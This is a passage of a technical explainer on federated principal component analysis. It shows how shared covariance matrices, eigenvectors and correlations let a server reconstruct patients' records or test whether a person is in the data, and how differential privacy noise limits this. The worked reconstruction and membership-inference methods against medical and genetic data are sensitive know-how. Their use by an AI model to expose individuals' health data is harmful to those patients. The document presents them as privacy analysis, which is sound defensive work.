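# Privacy leakage from covariance matrices in federated PCA, and how differential privacy limits it

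## How PCA is run on data that stays with its owners

Principal component analysis (PCA) condenses records with many measurements into a few numbers each. It finds the directions along which the records differ most, called the principal components, and describes each record by its position along them. Researchers use it on genetic sequences, gene activity and medical images, and Froelicher, Cho and colleagues (2023) also list uses in quantitative finance and recommender systems in *Scalable and Privacy-Preserving Federated Principal Component Analysis*. Most of these records describe people, and the hospitals or companies that hold them are often not allowed to share them.

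Federated PCA computes the components without pooling the data. Each holder of data, or client, computes a summary of its own records and sends only that summary to a server, which combines the summaries into components for everyone. The gain can be large. *A comprehensive experimental comparison between federated and centralized learning* tested classifiers that diagnose a form of leukaemia from the activity of more than 12,000 genes. No classifier beat chance on the raw measurements, but the classifiers worked after a federated PCA had reduced the measurements to 100 features. Whether the summaries keep the patients' data private depends on what they contain.

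### From four records to a principal component

Suppose four patients have two test results each: (7, 4), (6, 5), (4, 1) and (3, 2). The average is (5, 3). Subtracting the average from every record (centring) leaves (2, 1), (1, 2), (−1, −2) and (−2, −1).

We then multiply each result by itself and by the other result, and add up the products over the patients. The squares of the first result sum to 4 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 10, and the squares of the second also sum to 10. The products of the two results sum to 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 8. These sums form a 2×2 matrix with rows (10, 8) and (8, 10). The off-diagonal 8 is large and positive because the two results rise and fall together.

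An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and the eigenvalue is the factor by which it stretches. Multiplying this matrix by (1, 1) gives (18, 18), so (1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 18. Multiplying by (1, −1) gives (2, −2), so the other eigenvalue is 2. The first principal component is the eigenvector with the larger eigenvalue, (1, 1), and it accounts for 18 of the 20 units of variation, or 90%. Along this direction, the first two patients are both at 2.12 and the other two are both at −2.12. Describing each patient by this one number preserves the split between the high pair and the low pair but loses the differences within each pair.

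With d measurements per patient the matrix is d×d and has d eigenvectors, of which the analyst keeps the k with the largest eigenvalues.

### Why the clients can each do their part

If the records are the rows of a matrix X, the matrix in the example is XᵀX. It equals the sum of xxᵀ over the records, where xxᵀ is the d×d matrix of products between the measurements in x. This sum can be split among data owners however the records are divided. If hospital A holds the first two patients and hospital B the other two, each hospital's centred records give a matrix with rows (5, 4) and (4, 5), and adding the two matrices gives the full one, with rows (10, 8) and (8, 10).

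Each client's XᵀX is its local matrix, and the sum over all clients is the total matrix. The total matrix equals the one computed from the pooled records, so one message from each client gives the server the same components it would have computed from those records, however unevenly the patients are spread across clients. Hoefler, Mueller and Samek (2026), in *Collaborative Synthetic Data Generation for Knowledge Transfer in Federated Learning*, rely on the same property when they sum such matrices computed from images.

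There is one snag, which is that neither hospital knows the common average (5, 3). The fix is cheap: each client also sends the sum of its records and their number. A sends (13, 9) and 2, B sends (7, 3) and 2, and the server divides (20, 12) by 4. It can return the average so that the clients centre their records before computing anything else. Or the clients can do everything in one round, by building their local matrices from uncentred records and leaving the correction to the server:

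centred total = uncentred total − n·mmᵀ

Here n is the number of records and m is their average. In the example, the uncentred total has rows (110, 68) and (68, 46), and the correction has rows (100, 60) and (60, 36). The difference has rows (10, 8) and (8, 10), as before. Hoefler and colleagues use this formula divided by n. *FedPS* (Xu and Cormode, 2026) uses the one-feature version to compute the global mean and variance from a sum of squares, a sum and a count.

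The shortcut of having each hospital subtract its own average removes the difference between the hospitals, which in this example made up 18 of the 20 units of variation. A's records become (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), B's become the same, and the two hospitals' matrices add up to one with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Its leading eigenvector is (1, −1), at right angles to the correct one.

*A novel federated learning framework for medical imaging* (Piran Nanekaran and Ukwatta, 2025) contains this mistake. It applies federated PCA to prostate MRI scans from several medical centres. In their description, each centre sends its mean, its "scatter matrix" and its number of scans, which is enough to compute the PCA of the pooled data. But the algorithm as printed centres each batch of scans on that batch's own mean and adds up the results without a correction. With batches of one scan, the matrix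 would be all zeros. The result is therefore not the PCA of the pooled data, although losing the differences between centres may be useful when they use different scanners, as these did.

Piran Nanekaran and Ukwatta also call the method privacy-preserving because no raw data leaves a centre. Xu and Cormode, who use simpler statistics, do not claim that aggregates are free of leakage. They are right to be cautious, because local matrices can leak details of individual records, as *Differentially Private and Federated Structure Learning in Bayesian Networks* (2025) warns.

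### One matrix under many names

Papers call XᵀX the "scatter matrix", "second-moment matrix", "Gram matrix" or "covariance matrix", and some divide it by n. Strictly, a covariance matrix is computed from centred records, but Koskela, Kulkarni and Raninen (2026) note in *Federated Differentially Private Optimization via Low-Rank Preconditioning* that papers on private PCA commonly use the term for the uncentred matrix too.

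Many authors also store records as columns, which swaps the order of the product. The XXᵀ of Koskela and colleagues is therefore the XᵀX above, as are the EE′ of *Federated Learning in Distributed Medical Databases* (2018), a study of brain data, and the YYᵀ of *FPLIER* (2026), a method for gene-activity data. When records are rows, XXᵀ is instead the sample Gram matrix, the n×n matrix of inner products between patients. *Privacy-Preserving Clustering Algorithm and Parameter Selection for Collaborative Population Stratification* (2026) uses "Gram matrix" for a third object, the matrix of inner products between basis vectors that the parties have sent in. The safest check is the matrix's size, since XᵀX has one row per measurement and the sample Gram matrix has one row per patient.

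### What the clients send

To compare the options on a larger example, suppose 20 hospitals each hold records for 500 patients, with 100 measurements per patient, making 10,000 records in all. After centring and scaling, each record has length at most 1, where the length is the square root of the sum of the squared measurements. Each patient then adds at most 1 to the sum of the total matrix's eigenvalues, which is therefore at most 10,000. Suppose the two largest eigenvalues are 2,000 and 1,000. The first component then accounts for at least a fifth of the variation, and an analyst who keeps only that component has an eigengap (the last eigenvalue kept minus the first one dropped) of 1,000.

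*Federated horizontally partitioned principal component analysis for biomedical applications* (Hartebrodt and Röttger, 2022) compared the main ways of running such an analysis. The simplest message a site can send is its full local covariance matrix. For one of the 20 hospitals, this matrix has 100×100 = 10,000 entries, about half of them duplicates because the matrix is symmetric, while the records contain 50,000 numbers. But the matrix grows with the square of the number of measurements per patient. Gene-activity studies often have some 20,000 genes and a few hundred patients, so a local matrix has 400 million entries, far more than the data it summarises.

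Many methods therefore send less. Each client can compute the eigenvectors of its own local matrix and send only the top k′ of them with their eigenvalues. The server then either rebuilds an approximate local matrix from each message and adds these matrices up, or stacks the eigenvectors, scaled by their importance, and decomposes the stack. The 2018 brain study shares eigenvectors and eigenvalues this way. *Federated Principal Component Analysis* (Grammenos, Mendoza-Smith and colleagues, 2019) sends eigenvectors with singular values, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues, and merges them step by step up a tree of clients.

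This can make the components much less accurate. Hartebrodt and Röttger measured the angle between each federated component and its pooled counterpart. On MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, split into 20 equal parts, the first component was off by less than half a degree and the tenth by about 10 degrees. On cancer data divided by the clinic that had collected the tissue, the errors were 13 and 71 degrees. Small clinics cause much of this error, because a clinic with 20 patients can supply at most 20 eigenvectors, however many genes are measured. Ten federated components still reproduced the cancer data with an error only about 1% larger than ten pooled ones, but anyone interpreting the components gene by gene would have been misled.

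The remaining option uses smaller messages but more rounds. The server sends out a guess V, a d×k matrix with one column per component. Each client multiplies the guess by its local matrix and returns the product XᵀXV. The server adds the products, makes the columns perpendicular and of length 1 again, and sends out the result as the next guess. In the two-feature example, ignoring the rescaling, a first guess of (1, 0) becomes (10, 8) after one round and (164, 160) after two, which points almost along the diagonal. Each round multiplies the error by roughly the ratio of the first dropped eigenvalue to the last kept one. That ratio is 2/18 here and one half in the 20-hospital example, where ten rounds cut the error about a thousandfold.

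This procedure is called subspace iteration or, for a single component, power iteration. It converges to the exact pooled answer without anyone sending a d×d matrix, but it is slow. On the digit images at five sites, Hartebrodt and Röttger's implementation took 1,000 rounds and 20 minutes, compared with 27 seconds for sending the local matrices. Their stopping rule was very strict, and fewer rounds would probably be enough in practice.

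| Message | Numbers per client | In the 20-hospital example | Rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full local matrix | d×d | 10,000 | 1 | exact |
| Top k′ local eigenvectors with eigenvalues | d×k′ + k′ | 1,010 for k′ = 10 | 1 | approximate |
| Products XᵀXV | d×k per round | 100 per round for k = 1 | many | exact once converged |

### Who may be curious

Hartebrodt and Röttger point out that this design favours the server, which sees every intermediate step from every client. The literature usually assumes that the server follows the protocol but studies everything it receives, and calls such a party honest-but-curious or passive.

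The other clients see less, but they receive the final components and, in subspace iteration, each successive guess. They also know their own contributions, and several of them may pool their information. Froelicher and colleagues plan for the extreme case, in which all the parties but one collude against the last. The published components may also reach partners in the study, readers of a paper, and users of a model that has the components built in.

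Such an observer might try membership inference, which means deciding whether a known person's record was in the data, or reconstruction, which means recovering values the observer did not know. *A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy* (Karmitsa, Airola and colleagues, 2025) describes real cases of both. In 2008 geneticists showed how to tell whether a person had contributed DNA to a mixture used in genetic studies, and researchers at the US Census Bureau later rebuilt individual records from the published summaries of the 2010 census.

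A method that protects data from one observer may not protect it from another. Froelicher and colleagues encrypt the whole computation, so no party sees an intermediate result. They still extracted two components in 3.5 hours from the records of 9,098 lung cancer patients, divided among six data providers. But the encryption doesn't limit what the finished components reveal to the people who receive them. *Threat Models for Differential Privacy*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the reverse case, in which a server collects raw data and adds noise to whatever it publishes. Readers then learn little about any one person, but someone who hacks the server can read all the raw data.

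### The two protections, defined

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol in which each client submits a list of numbers and the server receives only the sum of the lists (*Distributed HDMM*, 2025). It suits PCA well because a local matrix is a list of d×d numbers, and it suits the products XᵀXV equally well. It does not directly fit methods in which the server stacks the clients' eigenvectors, because stacking is not addition. The server still sees the sum, which can reveal information about the clients' data.

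Differential privacy (DP) limits what an output can reveal about any one record, whoever looks at it. NIST describes it as adding random noise that obscures individuals while the data stay useful for statistics. Formally, let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by the addition or removal of one record. A randomised computation M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

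P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

A small ε means the output would have been almost as likely without the patient. Suppose δ is 0 and an observer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain patient is in the data. With ε = 0.1, no output can raise that estimate above 52.5%, and with ε = 1 the limit is 73%. The δ is an allowance, ideally tiny, for outputs that break the ε bound.

Sensitivity is the most that one record can change the released quantity. For a matrix, the usual measure of change is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Removing a patient x subtracts xxᵀ from the total matrix, and the Frobenius norm of xxᵀ is the squared length of x. In the 20-hospital example, the sensitivity is therefore at most 1 if the average that the hospitals subtract stays fixed when the patient is removed.

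The Gaussian mechanism adds independent normal noise to every entry of the quantity before releasing it. The noise's standard deviation σ is proportional to the sensitivity, by a factor that depends on ε and δ. Private PCA gets easier as the data get larger because the eigenvalues grow with the number of patients and σ does not. If the clients also send sums of records for centring, those sums need noise too, and Hoefler and colleagues split the privacy allowance equally between the sums and the matrices.

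The same guarantee covers anything the server computes from the noisy matrix alone, including the principal components. It does not cover results that are computed using the original records again. Hartebrodt and Röttger stress that most analyses in bioinformatics go on to use each patient's position along the components, and computing those positions requires the patient's data again. If a hospital publishes a scatter plot of its patients along differentially private components, the plot itself is not differentially private.

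## What one client's matrix reveals about its records

### One record, or two

A phone in a health study may hold a single record. Suppose that record is x = (3, −1, 2), three measurements after centring on the common average. The phone's local matrix xxᵀ has rows (9, −3, 6), (−3, 1, −2) and (6, −2, 4).

Each column of this matrix is the whole record multiplied by one of its own entries, and the diagonal entry in that column is the square of the multiplier. The server can therefore recover the record, except for its overall sign, by dividing any column with a nonzero diagonal entry by the square root of that entry. The first column gives (9, −3, 6)/3 = (3, −1, 2). The second gives (−3, 1, −2)/1, which is the same record with every sign flipped. If the measurements are uncentred ages and weights, which cannot be negative, the server can determine the sign too.

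A client with two records has hardly more privacy than a client with one if it also sends the sum and number of its records for centring. Hospital A in the four-patient example held (7, 4) and (6, 5). It sent its uncentred local matrix, with rows (85, 58) and (58, 41), along with the sum (13, 9) and the number 2. The server can use the sum and number to compute the hospital's average, m = (6.5, 4.5), and then subtract n·mmᵀ from the matrix. This leaves a matrix with rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5).

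Two records lie at equal distances on either side of their average m, at m + h and m − h, so the remainder is 2hhᵀ. Halving it and applying the one-record method gives h = (0.5, −0.5). The records are then m + h = (7, 4) and m − h = (6, 5). The unknown sign of h doesn't matter here, since flipping it only swaps the two patients. The same steps work with 20,000 measurements per patient.

### Fewer records than measurements

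For larger clients, we can start with the eigenvectors whose eigenvalue is zero, which are exactly the directions perpendicular to every record. If v is perpendicular to every record, then Xv = 0 and so XᵀXv = 0. The converse holds because vᵀXᵀXv is the squared length of Xv. All the records therefore lie in the space spanned by the other eigenvectors. A client with n records and d measurements per record has at least d − n zero eigenvalues whenever n is smaller than d.

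This gives a membership test. For example, a client with the records (1, 2, 1) and (2, 1, 0) has a matrix with rows (5, 4, 1), (4, 5, 2) and (1, 2, 1). Multiplying this matrix by v = (−1, 2, −3) gives zero, and both records have inner product 0 with v. An attacker who wonders whether a person with the record (1, 1, 1) is a patient there can compute that record's inner product with v, which is −2, and rule the person out.

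Mixtures of real records also pass this test, but a stricter version rules out many of them. It uses G⁺, the pseudo-inverse of the local matrix G, which inverts G on the directions with nonzero eigenvalues and ignores the rest. If the records are linearly independent, xᵀG⁺x equals 1 for each record x. For the average of the two records above, (1.5, 1.5, 0.5), it equals 0.5, so the average fails the stricter test.

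In a clinic with 20 patients and 20,000 gene measurements, the records occupy at most 20 of 20,000 dimensions, and a stranger's profile would almost never fall into that space by accident. An attacker who has someone's profile from another laboratory would have to allow for measurement error and look for a small component outside the space instead of a zero one. Once a client has at least as many independent records as measurements, the zero eigenvalues are gone and this test goes with them. (Statistical tests for membership remain possible, and they matter most for the total matrix.)

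### The case for sharing the matrix anyway

There is a serious argument on the other side. Let Q be any n×n orthogonal matrix, meaning that QᵀQ is the identity, so that Q rotates or reflects without stretching. Then

(QX)ᵀ(QX) = XᵀQᵀQX = XᵀX.

Multiplying the record matrix X by an orthogonal matrix Q mixes the records but leaves the local matrix unchanged. For example, suppose hospital A has two patients whose records, centred on the common average, are (2, 1) and (1, 2). Its matrix has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). A second hospital with patients at about (2.12, 2.12) and (0.71, −0.71) produces the same matrix, so no amount of computing can tell the two hospitals apart from the matrix alone.

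*HFedATM* (Nguyen, Phan and colleagues, 2025) relies on this argument. Its method merges neural networks that different clients have trained. Each client sends XᵀX for the activations (the numbers a layer computes for each example) in some of its network's layers. A theorem in the appendix states that nobody can recover X uniquely from XᵀX, and the paper concludes that this substantially reduces the privacy risk.

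The theorem is correct except in the one-record case, where only a sign is undetermined, but the printed proof multiplies on the wrong side. It replaces X with XQ, which changes XᵀX to QᵀXᵀXQ, in general a different matrix. The error seems to come from mixing two conventions. The paper's activation matrices have one column per example, and for matrices of that shape the merging step needs XXᵀ, which stays the same when XQ replaces X.

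The larger problem is what the theorem leaves out. "Not uniquely recoverable" covers everything from total ignorance to a single missing number, so it helps to count. If n is at most d and the records are linearly independent, choosing Q means choosing n(n−1)/2 numbers. If the server also has the sum of the records, Q must leave that sum unchanged, and the count drops to (n−1)(n−2)/2. For records with 20,000 measurements each, this gives:

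| Records | Numbers in the records | Left open by the matrix | Left open by the matrix and the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 0 (only a sign) | 0 |
| 2 | 40,000 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 80,000 | 6 | 3 |
| 20 | 400,000 | 190 | 171 |

The matrix determines less of the data when a client has more records than measurements. One of the 20 hospitals from the earlier example has 500 patients with 100 measurements each. Its records contain 50,000 numbers and its matrix has only 5,050 distinct entries, which leaves 44,950 numbers undetermined. The rotation argument therefore gives a hospital like this real protection against anyone who knows only the matrix, but it gives the 20-patient gene clinic very little.

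The networks in Nguyen and colleagues' work may well be closer to the clinic. Nguyen and colleagues define X as one mini-batch, which in their case has 32 examples, so at most 496 numbers are left undetermined in any layer with 32 or more activations. As a better protection, they offer the option of adding differential privacy noise to the matrices. With ε of 1 or more, they lost less than 2% accuracy on all four of their datasets.

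Ma, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Knowledge-Guided Localized Global Distribution Alignment for Federated Learning*, make a similar argument about a different observer, someone who sees what the server sends back. In their method, a pretrained network converts each client's images into embeddings, which are lists of numbers. For each class of image, such as "truck", a client uploads the average and covariance matrix of its embeddings. The server combines these uploads and returns the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the global covariance matrix. The paper argues that recovering anyone's data from these eigenvectors and eigenvalues is a problem with infinitely many solutions.

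That may be fair for the other clients, but the server holds each client's matrix and average for every class. If a client has only one picture of a truck, its truck average is that picture's embedding, and if it has two, the server can recover both embeddings by the method that worked on hospital A. The paper's largest experiment probably had such clients, because it deliberately split the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 very unevenly among 500 clients, with an average of ten images per client in each class. When the images come from several sources, such as photographs and sketches, the paper's method also sends the class averages to other clients.

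Ma and colleagues also argue that low rank (many zero eigenvalues) protects privacy, because a client then sees only the main directions of the data. When the rank is low because there are few records, I think it instead makes them more exposed, since every record lies entirely within those directions.

An experiment would be more persuasive than a theorem about uniqueness, and Guan, Zhou and Gu (2025) ran one in *Capture Global Feature Statistics for One-Shot Federated Learning*. Their clients upload the matrix and the per-class sums of image features, again computed by a pretrained network. They imagined a client with only four images, all of aquarium fish, and ran a standard method for reconstructing images from features. The method produced clear images from the raw features but poor ones from the uploaded sums, and they concluded that the uploads cannot be used to recover the data.

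One failed attack is weak evidence for that. The four fish images have 512 features each, or 2,048 numbers in total, and the matrix and the sum together fix all but three degrees of freedom. A determined attacker would first search that small space for four plausible lists of features, and only then try to reconstruct the images. Guan and colleagues point out that their server needs only totals, so secure aggregation could hide every upload. They also offer an option with less overhead that hides only the number of images per class, and this option depends on the fish experiment.

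### Values that can only be 0 or 1

The rotated patients in these examples have values like 2.12 and 0.71. Many medical records can't contain such values because they list a test as either positive or negative. An attacker who knows this can discard nearly every rotation.

Hanada, Shimokawa and Maruo (2026), in *Differentially Private One-Shot Federated Inference for Linear Mixed Models*, demonstrate this on real COVID-19 tests from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. The hospital's cardiology site tested three patients. For each one the data record whether the test was positive, whether the patient was male, and whether the test took place at a drive-through, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The site's local matrix is

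| | Positive | Male | Drive-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Male | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Drive-through | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With 0/1 values, a diagonal entry counts the patients who have a feature, and an off-diagonal entry counts those who have both features. Here, one patient tested positive, one was male, none used the drive-through, and no male tested positive. The positive patient must therefore be female, with the record (1, 0, 0). The male patient's record must be (0, 1, 0), and the remaining patient, also female, must have (0, 0, 0). Anyone who can identify the male patient learns that he tested negative. Either female patient who knows her own result can infer the other's.

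A computer can do the same for larger sites by solving a 0–1 integer programme, a search for yes/no choices that satisfy a set of linear equations. Three features allow eight possible records, from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1). Number these patterns r = 1 to 8, and let a(i, r) be 1 if patient i has pattern r and 0 otherwise. The equations are:

- for each patient i, the sum of a(i, r) over all patterns is 1, so everyone has exactly one pattern;
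- for each pair of features j and k, including j = k, the number of chosen patterns with a 1 in both places equals the matrix entry (j, k).

For the cardiology site, this gives nine equations with 24 yes/no unknowns. Hanada and colleagues checked by exhaustive search that the solution is unique apart from the order of the patients.

With three yes/no features, the number of patients and the matrix determine everything except how many patients have all three features. The smallest example of two different sites with the same matrix has four patients at each: (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) at one, and (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0) at the other. Every site with three or fewer patients is therefore completely exposed, whatever its patients' values are. In the Philadelphia data, a quarter of the sites had at most four patients.

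Large clients can also leak individual records, and the server needs no integer programme to recover them. The column of XᵀX for a yes/no feature is the sum of the records of all patients who have that feature. If only one patient has it, the column is that patient's record. Suppose only one of a hospital's 500 patients has a rare diagnosis, and the records also contain age and blood pressure. If the uncentred column for the diagnosis begins 1, 54, 130, then the patient is 54 years old with a blood pressure of 130, and the rest of the column gives the patient's other recorded values. If the matrix is centred, the server can undo the centring if it knows each feature's average and the number of patients.

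Leaving out the rare column may not help either. Analysts often code a category such as occupation as a set of yes/no columns, with each patient marked yes in exactly one. The local matrix's columns for all the occupations then add up to the sum of the records. If the client sends that sum and the columns for every occupation except the rare one, the server can find the missing column by subtraction.

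### Correlations are counts in disguise

Papers often print correlations instead of products, which looks safer but may not be. Suppose a study of n people reports that a of them carry one genetic variant and b carry another, and that the correlation between the two is r. The number c who carry both is then

c = (ab + r·√(a(n−a)·b(n−b))) / n.

With n = 10, a = 4, b = 5 and a printed correlation of 0.41, the formula gives 3.004. The count must be a whole number, so it is 3, despite the rounding in the printed correlation. The attacker can therefore convert a table of such correlations back into the matrix of counts and go on to the integer programme. If a paper prints only r², the attacker must also work out the signs.

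In 2009, Rui Wang and colleagues showed that the kinds of statistics routinely published in genetic studies, including correlations, could be enough to recover participants' genetic variants. The DNA-mixture attack of 2008 had revealed only whether someone was a participant.

### How much noise stops the integer programme

Hanada and colleagues also measured how often the attack succeeds. They simulated sites with 2 to 20 patients and 3, 5 or 10 yes/no features, set each value by a fair coin flip, and repeated each combination 10,000 times. Without noise, the programme often recovered the complete table, especially at small sites. They then added normally distributed noise to the matrix, rounded the entries to whole numbers and ran the programme again. Even moderate noise reduced the rate of complete recovery to nearly zero. The share of individual values recovered correctly fell more gradually,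 as expected, because guessing already gets half of them right.

The paper labels its noise levels by a baseline ε₀, but the actual privacy parameter is ε = 2pε₀, where p is the number of features. With three features, ε₀ = 4 therefore means ε = 24. This guarantees almost no privacy, because it allows the probability of an output to change by a factor of about 26 billion when one patient's record changes.

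The attack fails because it rounds the noisy entries to whole numbers. At ε₀ = 4 the noise has a standard deviation of 0.78, so about half the entries round to the wrong number, and the programme then looks for an exact solution to incorrect equations. An attacker who skipped the rounding and searched for the 0/1 table that best fits the noisy matrix would presumably do better, though the simulation doesn't show by how much.

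Adding noise had a small effect on the results with real data. The researchers added noise to each site's summaries and fitted a regression to 15,524 test records, predicting a measure of viral load from age, sex and drive-through testing. At ε₀ = 4, the fitted coefficients moved by a distance of 0.008 in the median run and 0.025 at the 99th percentile. The standard errors grew by 8% in the median run.

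At ε₀ = 1, which still means ε = 6 for three features, the median distance was also small, at 0.035. But in at least one run in ten the distance exceeded 43, and the standard errors grew by a factor of hundreds of thousands. Results were worse in simulations with six covariates than with the Philadelphia data. With 20 sites and ε₀ = 4, the average estimated standard error for one coefficient was more than 1,000 times too large.

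Adding a little noise stops this attack without much loss of accuracy, but a meaningful privacy guarantee reduces accuracy much more when every small site has to add its own noise.

### What the attacker already knows

Outside knowledge also removes the ambiguity, whatever kind of values the records contain. In the simplest case, an attacker already knows some of the records, perhaps because several patients have pooled theirs. The attacker subtracts yyᵀ for each known record y, which leaves the matrix of the others. If only one record is left, the one-record method recovers it. Similarly, if a client adds one patient and sends its matrix again, the attacker can subtract the old matrix from the new one to get the matrix of that patient's record alone.

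More often an attacker knows a few things about everyone. Suppose a clinic has three patients, Ann, Ben and Cem, and the attacker knows that Ann and Ben are over 60, Ben and Cem smoke, and Ann and Cem live in town. The attacker wants to learn who has a certain diagnosis. The local matrix shows that one of the patients over 60 has it, one of the smokers has it, and both patients in town have it. Ann and Cem therefore have the diagnosis, and Ben doesn't.

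These are three linear equations in three unknowns. In general, the entry of XᵀX for a known column u and a secret column s is uᵀs, so each known column gives one equation. With n linearly independent known columns, the attacker can solve for s exactly, even if s contains blood pressures rather than diagnoses. In the 20-patient gene clinic, someone who knew every patient's activity for 20 genes with linearly independent columns could compute it for the other 19,980. Because the attacker knows which patient each known value belongs to, they can also match each recovered value to a patient, which the unordered list from the integer programme does not allow.

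Kasiviswanathan, Rudelson and Smith (2012), in *The Power of Linear Reconstruction Attacks*, worked out how well such attacks survive noise. In their setting each of n people has d known yes/no attributes and one secret yes/no attribute. A curator publishes noisy counts of how many people have the secret attribute together with each known one, which are exactly the secret column's entries in XᵀX. (Their theorems also cover combinations of several known attributes, which give more equations but which a PCA matrix doesn't contain.)

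The attacker uses least squares to find the secret values that best fit the counts, then rounds each value to 0 or 1. If no count is off by more than β, the attacker gets at most 4dβ²/s² people wrong. Here s is the smallest singular value of the matrix of known attributes, which measures how far the equations are from being redundant. If the known attributes behave like independent coin flips and somewhat outnumber the people, s² is proportional to d, so the number of errors is at most a constant times β².

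Protecting more than a vanishing fraction of the people therefore requires noise on the order of √n per count. With 10,000 patients and an even larger number of known genetic variants, rounding each count to the nearest ten introduces errors of at most 5, far below √n = 100, so I wouldn't rely on it. Hiding or badly distorting a few counts doesn't help much either, because a second version of the attack, which minimises the sum of the absolute errors, still works when a constant fraction of the counts are arbitrarily wrong.

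Least squares is also faster than the integer programme. Its number of steps grows in proportion to dn², while an integer programme can become too slow to solve as the number of features rises. A defence that relies on the search being too hard therefore fails against an attacker who knows enough columns.

The known columns may even come from the analysis itself. Genetic studies commonly run a PCA first and then use each patient's position along the components in a regression. In their paper on *sPLINK*, a tool for genetic studies across several institutions, Nasirigerdeh, Torkzadehmahani and colleagues (2022) cite work showing that a server could recover genetic variants or other yes/no values from this combination in a reasonable time, even if the PCA and the regression were each perfectly private on their own. They also warn that XᵀX, summed over all institutions, can reveal patients'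 sex when a study has about as many patients as adjustment variables. A single institution has fewer patients, so its own matrix reaches this point with fewer adjustment variables.

### When the values are neither discrete nor known

Even if the server knows none of the values and they can be any number, it may still be able to work out the rotation from the shape of their distribution. From the local matrix, the server can compute a matrix R with RᵀR = XᵀX, and R equals QX for some unknown rotation or reflection Q. With two records, each measurement can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are its values in those records. The server can draw the same cloud of points, but rotated by an unknown angle or reflected.

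If every value were +1 or −1, the points would sit on the corners of a square, and the server could rotate them until the square's sides lined up with the axes. Other distributions also have a visible orientation, though less clearly. The normal distribution is the exception, because independent normal values with equal variance form a round cloud that looks the same from every angle.

Independent component analysis is the standard method for finding such a rotation, and it works for more than two records. It needs many more measurements than records, and the values must vary independently and not be normally distributed. Real measurements are correlated and patients resemble one another, so I expect a rougher recovery than under these ideal conditions. Even so, the rotation argument alone doesn't show that the records are protected, because it holds fully only if the rotated records are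 as plausible as the real ones.

### Products between patients instead of measurements

Some analyses use the sample Gram matrix K = XXᵀ, which contains the inner products between patients. Replacing X with XQ, where Q is orthogonal, leaves K unchanged, so an attacker cannot determine the measurements from K alone. K does still reveal the relations between patients. For example, the squared distance between patients i and j is K(i, i) + K(j, j) − 2K(i, j). For the centred patients (2, 1) and (1, 2), that is 5 + 5 − 8 = 2.

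In genetic data, a small distance between two records can reveal that they belong to relatives or to the same person. An attacker who already knows d linearly independent records from another source can solve for all the others.

### When a local matrix is dangerous

Unlike the gene clinic, the 500-patient hospital has five times as many patients as measurements, so its matrix will normally have no zero eigenvalues to test against. Even a server that knew every patient's other 99 measurements would have only 99 products involving blood pressure, too few to determine all 500 blood pressures. If all the values are continuous and the server knows little about the patients, the matrix reveals how the measurements vary together but does not determine individual records. However, if a yes/no column has a 1 on the diagonal, the matrix does reveal one patient's record.

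The gene clinic has few records and many features, so its matrix is vulnerable even to an attacker with no outside information. Anyone who has a person's gene profile can test whether that person is in the clinic's data, and an attacker who knows the values of 20 genes for each patient can recover the rest. If the clinic records genetic variants instead of gene activity, the values are also discrete, and the attacker may not need the 20 known values.

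Both kinds of client often take part in the same study, and a study that averages 500 patients per site can still include a site with three. The numbers to check before anyone sends a matrix are the size of the smallest client and the size of each client's rarest category.

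## Messages that reveal the matrix without sending it

A clinic that considers its local covariance matrix too revealing might send one of the smaller messages instead, such as eigenvectors or the products used in subspace iteration. In many cases, though, the server can compute the matrix from these messages and do everything it could have done if the clinic had sent the matrix itself.

### A complete set of eigenvectors

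A symmetric matrix A with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … and perpendicular eigenvectors v₁, v₂, … of length 1 satisfies

A = λ₁v₁v₁ᵀ + λ₂v₂v₂ᵀ + …

Terms with an eigenvalue of zero vanish, so a client that sends all its other eigenvectors and their eigenvalues reveals its matrix. Hospital A's centred matrix, with rows (5, 4) and (4, 5), has eigenvalue 9 in the direction (1, 1) and eigenvalue 1 in the direction (1, −1). The first term is a matrix with 4.5 in every entry, the second has rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), and their sum is the original matrix.

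In *Efficacy of federated learning on genomic data*, Kolobkov, Mishra Sharma and colleagues (2024) had clients send such a complete set. To simulate genetic testing companies on different continents working together to predict customers' ancestry, they divided the 1000 Genomes data, a public collection of human genomes, by ancestry among five clients with 509 to 682 people each. After filtering, about 65,000 genetic variants per person remained. They chose federated PCA because computing the components centrally would disclose the data. But they wanted an exact PCA, so each client sent its eigenvalues and the largest available number of eigenvectors, one fewer than its number of people. Records centred on their own average span at most that many dimensions, so this left out nothing from the client's covariance matrix.

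With 500 people, the message consists of 499 eigenvectors of 65,000 numbers each, or about 32 million numbers, almost as many as the genotypes contain. The server lacks only the rotation and the client's average, which together contain less than 1% as many numbers. Each genotype can only be 0, 1 or 2, which rules out most rotations, but searching for the right one might still be impractical at this size. The membership test is much easier. Once the server has the client's average, which federated PCA often collects for centring, the test needs only a multiplication. Kolobkov and colleagues assumed that the parties trusted each other, left out additional protections and noted that real collaborations might need them.

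Leaving out the eigenvalues would not prevent the membership test, because the eigenvectors alone determine the space that contains the records. Sending only the top k′ eigenvectors hides part of the matrix, with the loss of accuracy that Hartebrodt and Röttger measured. But it hides nothing for a client with k′ or fewer records, and it gives little protection to a patient with extreme values, whose record can nearly determine the direction of the first eigenvector.

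### Products with a known guess

In subspace iteration, the server sends a guess V with k columns, and the client returns AV, where A = XᵀX is its local matrix. AV can reveal A when the client has few records, even though it is much smaller than A, because the server knows V and a matrix built from few records has few unknowns.

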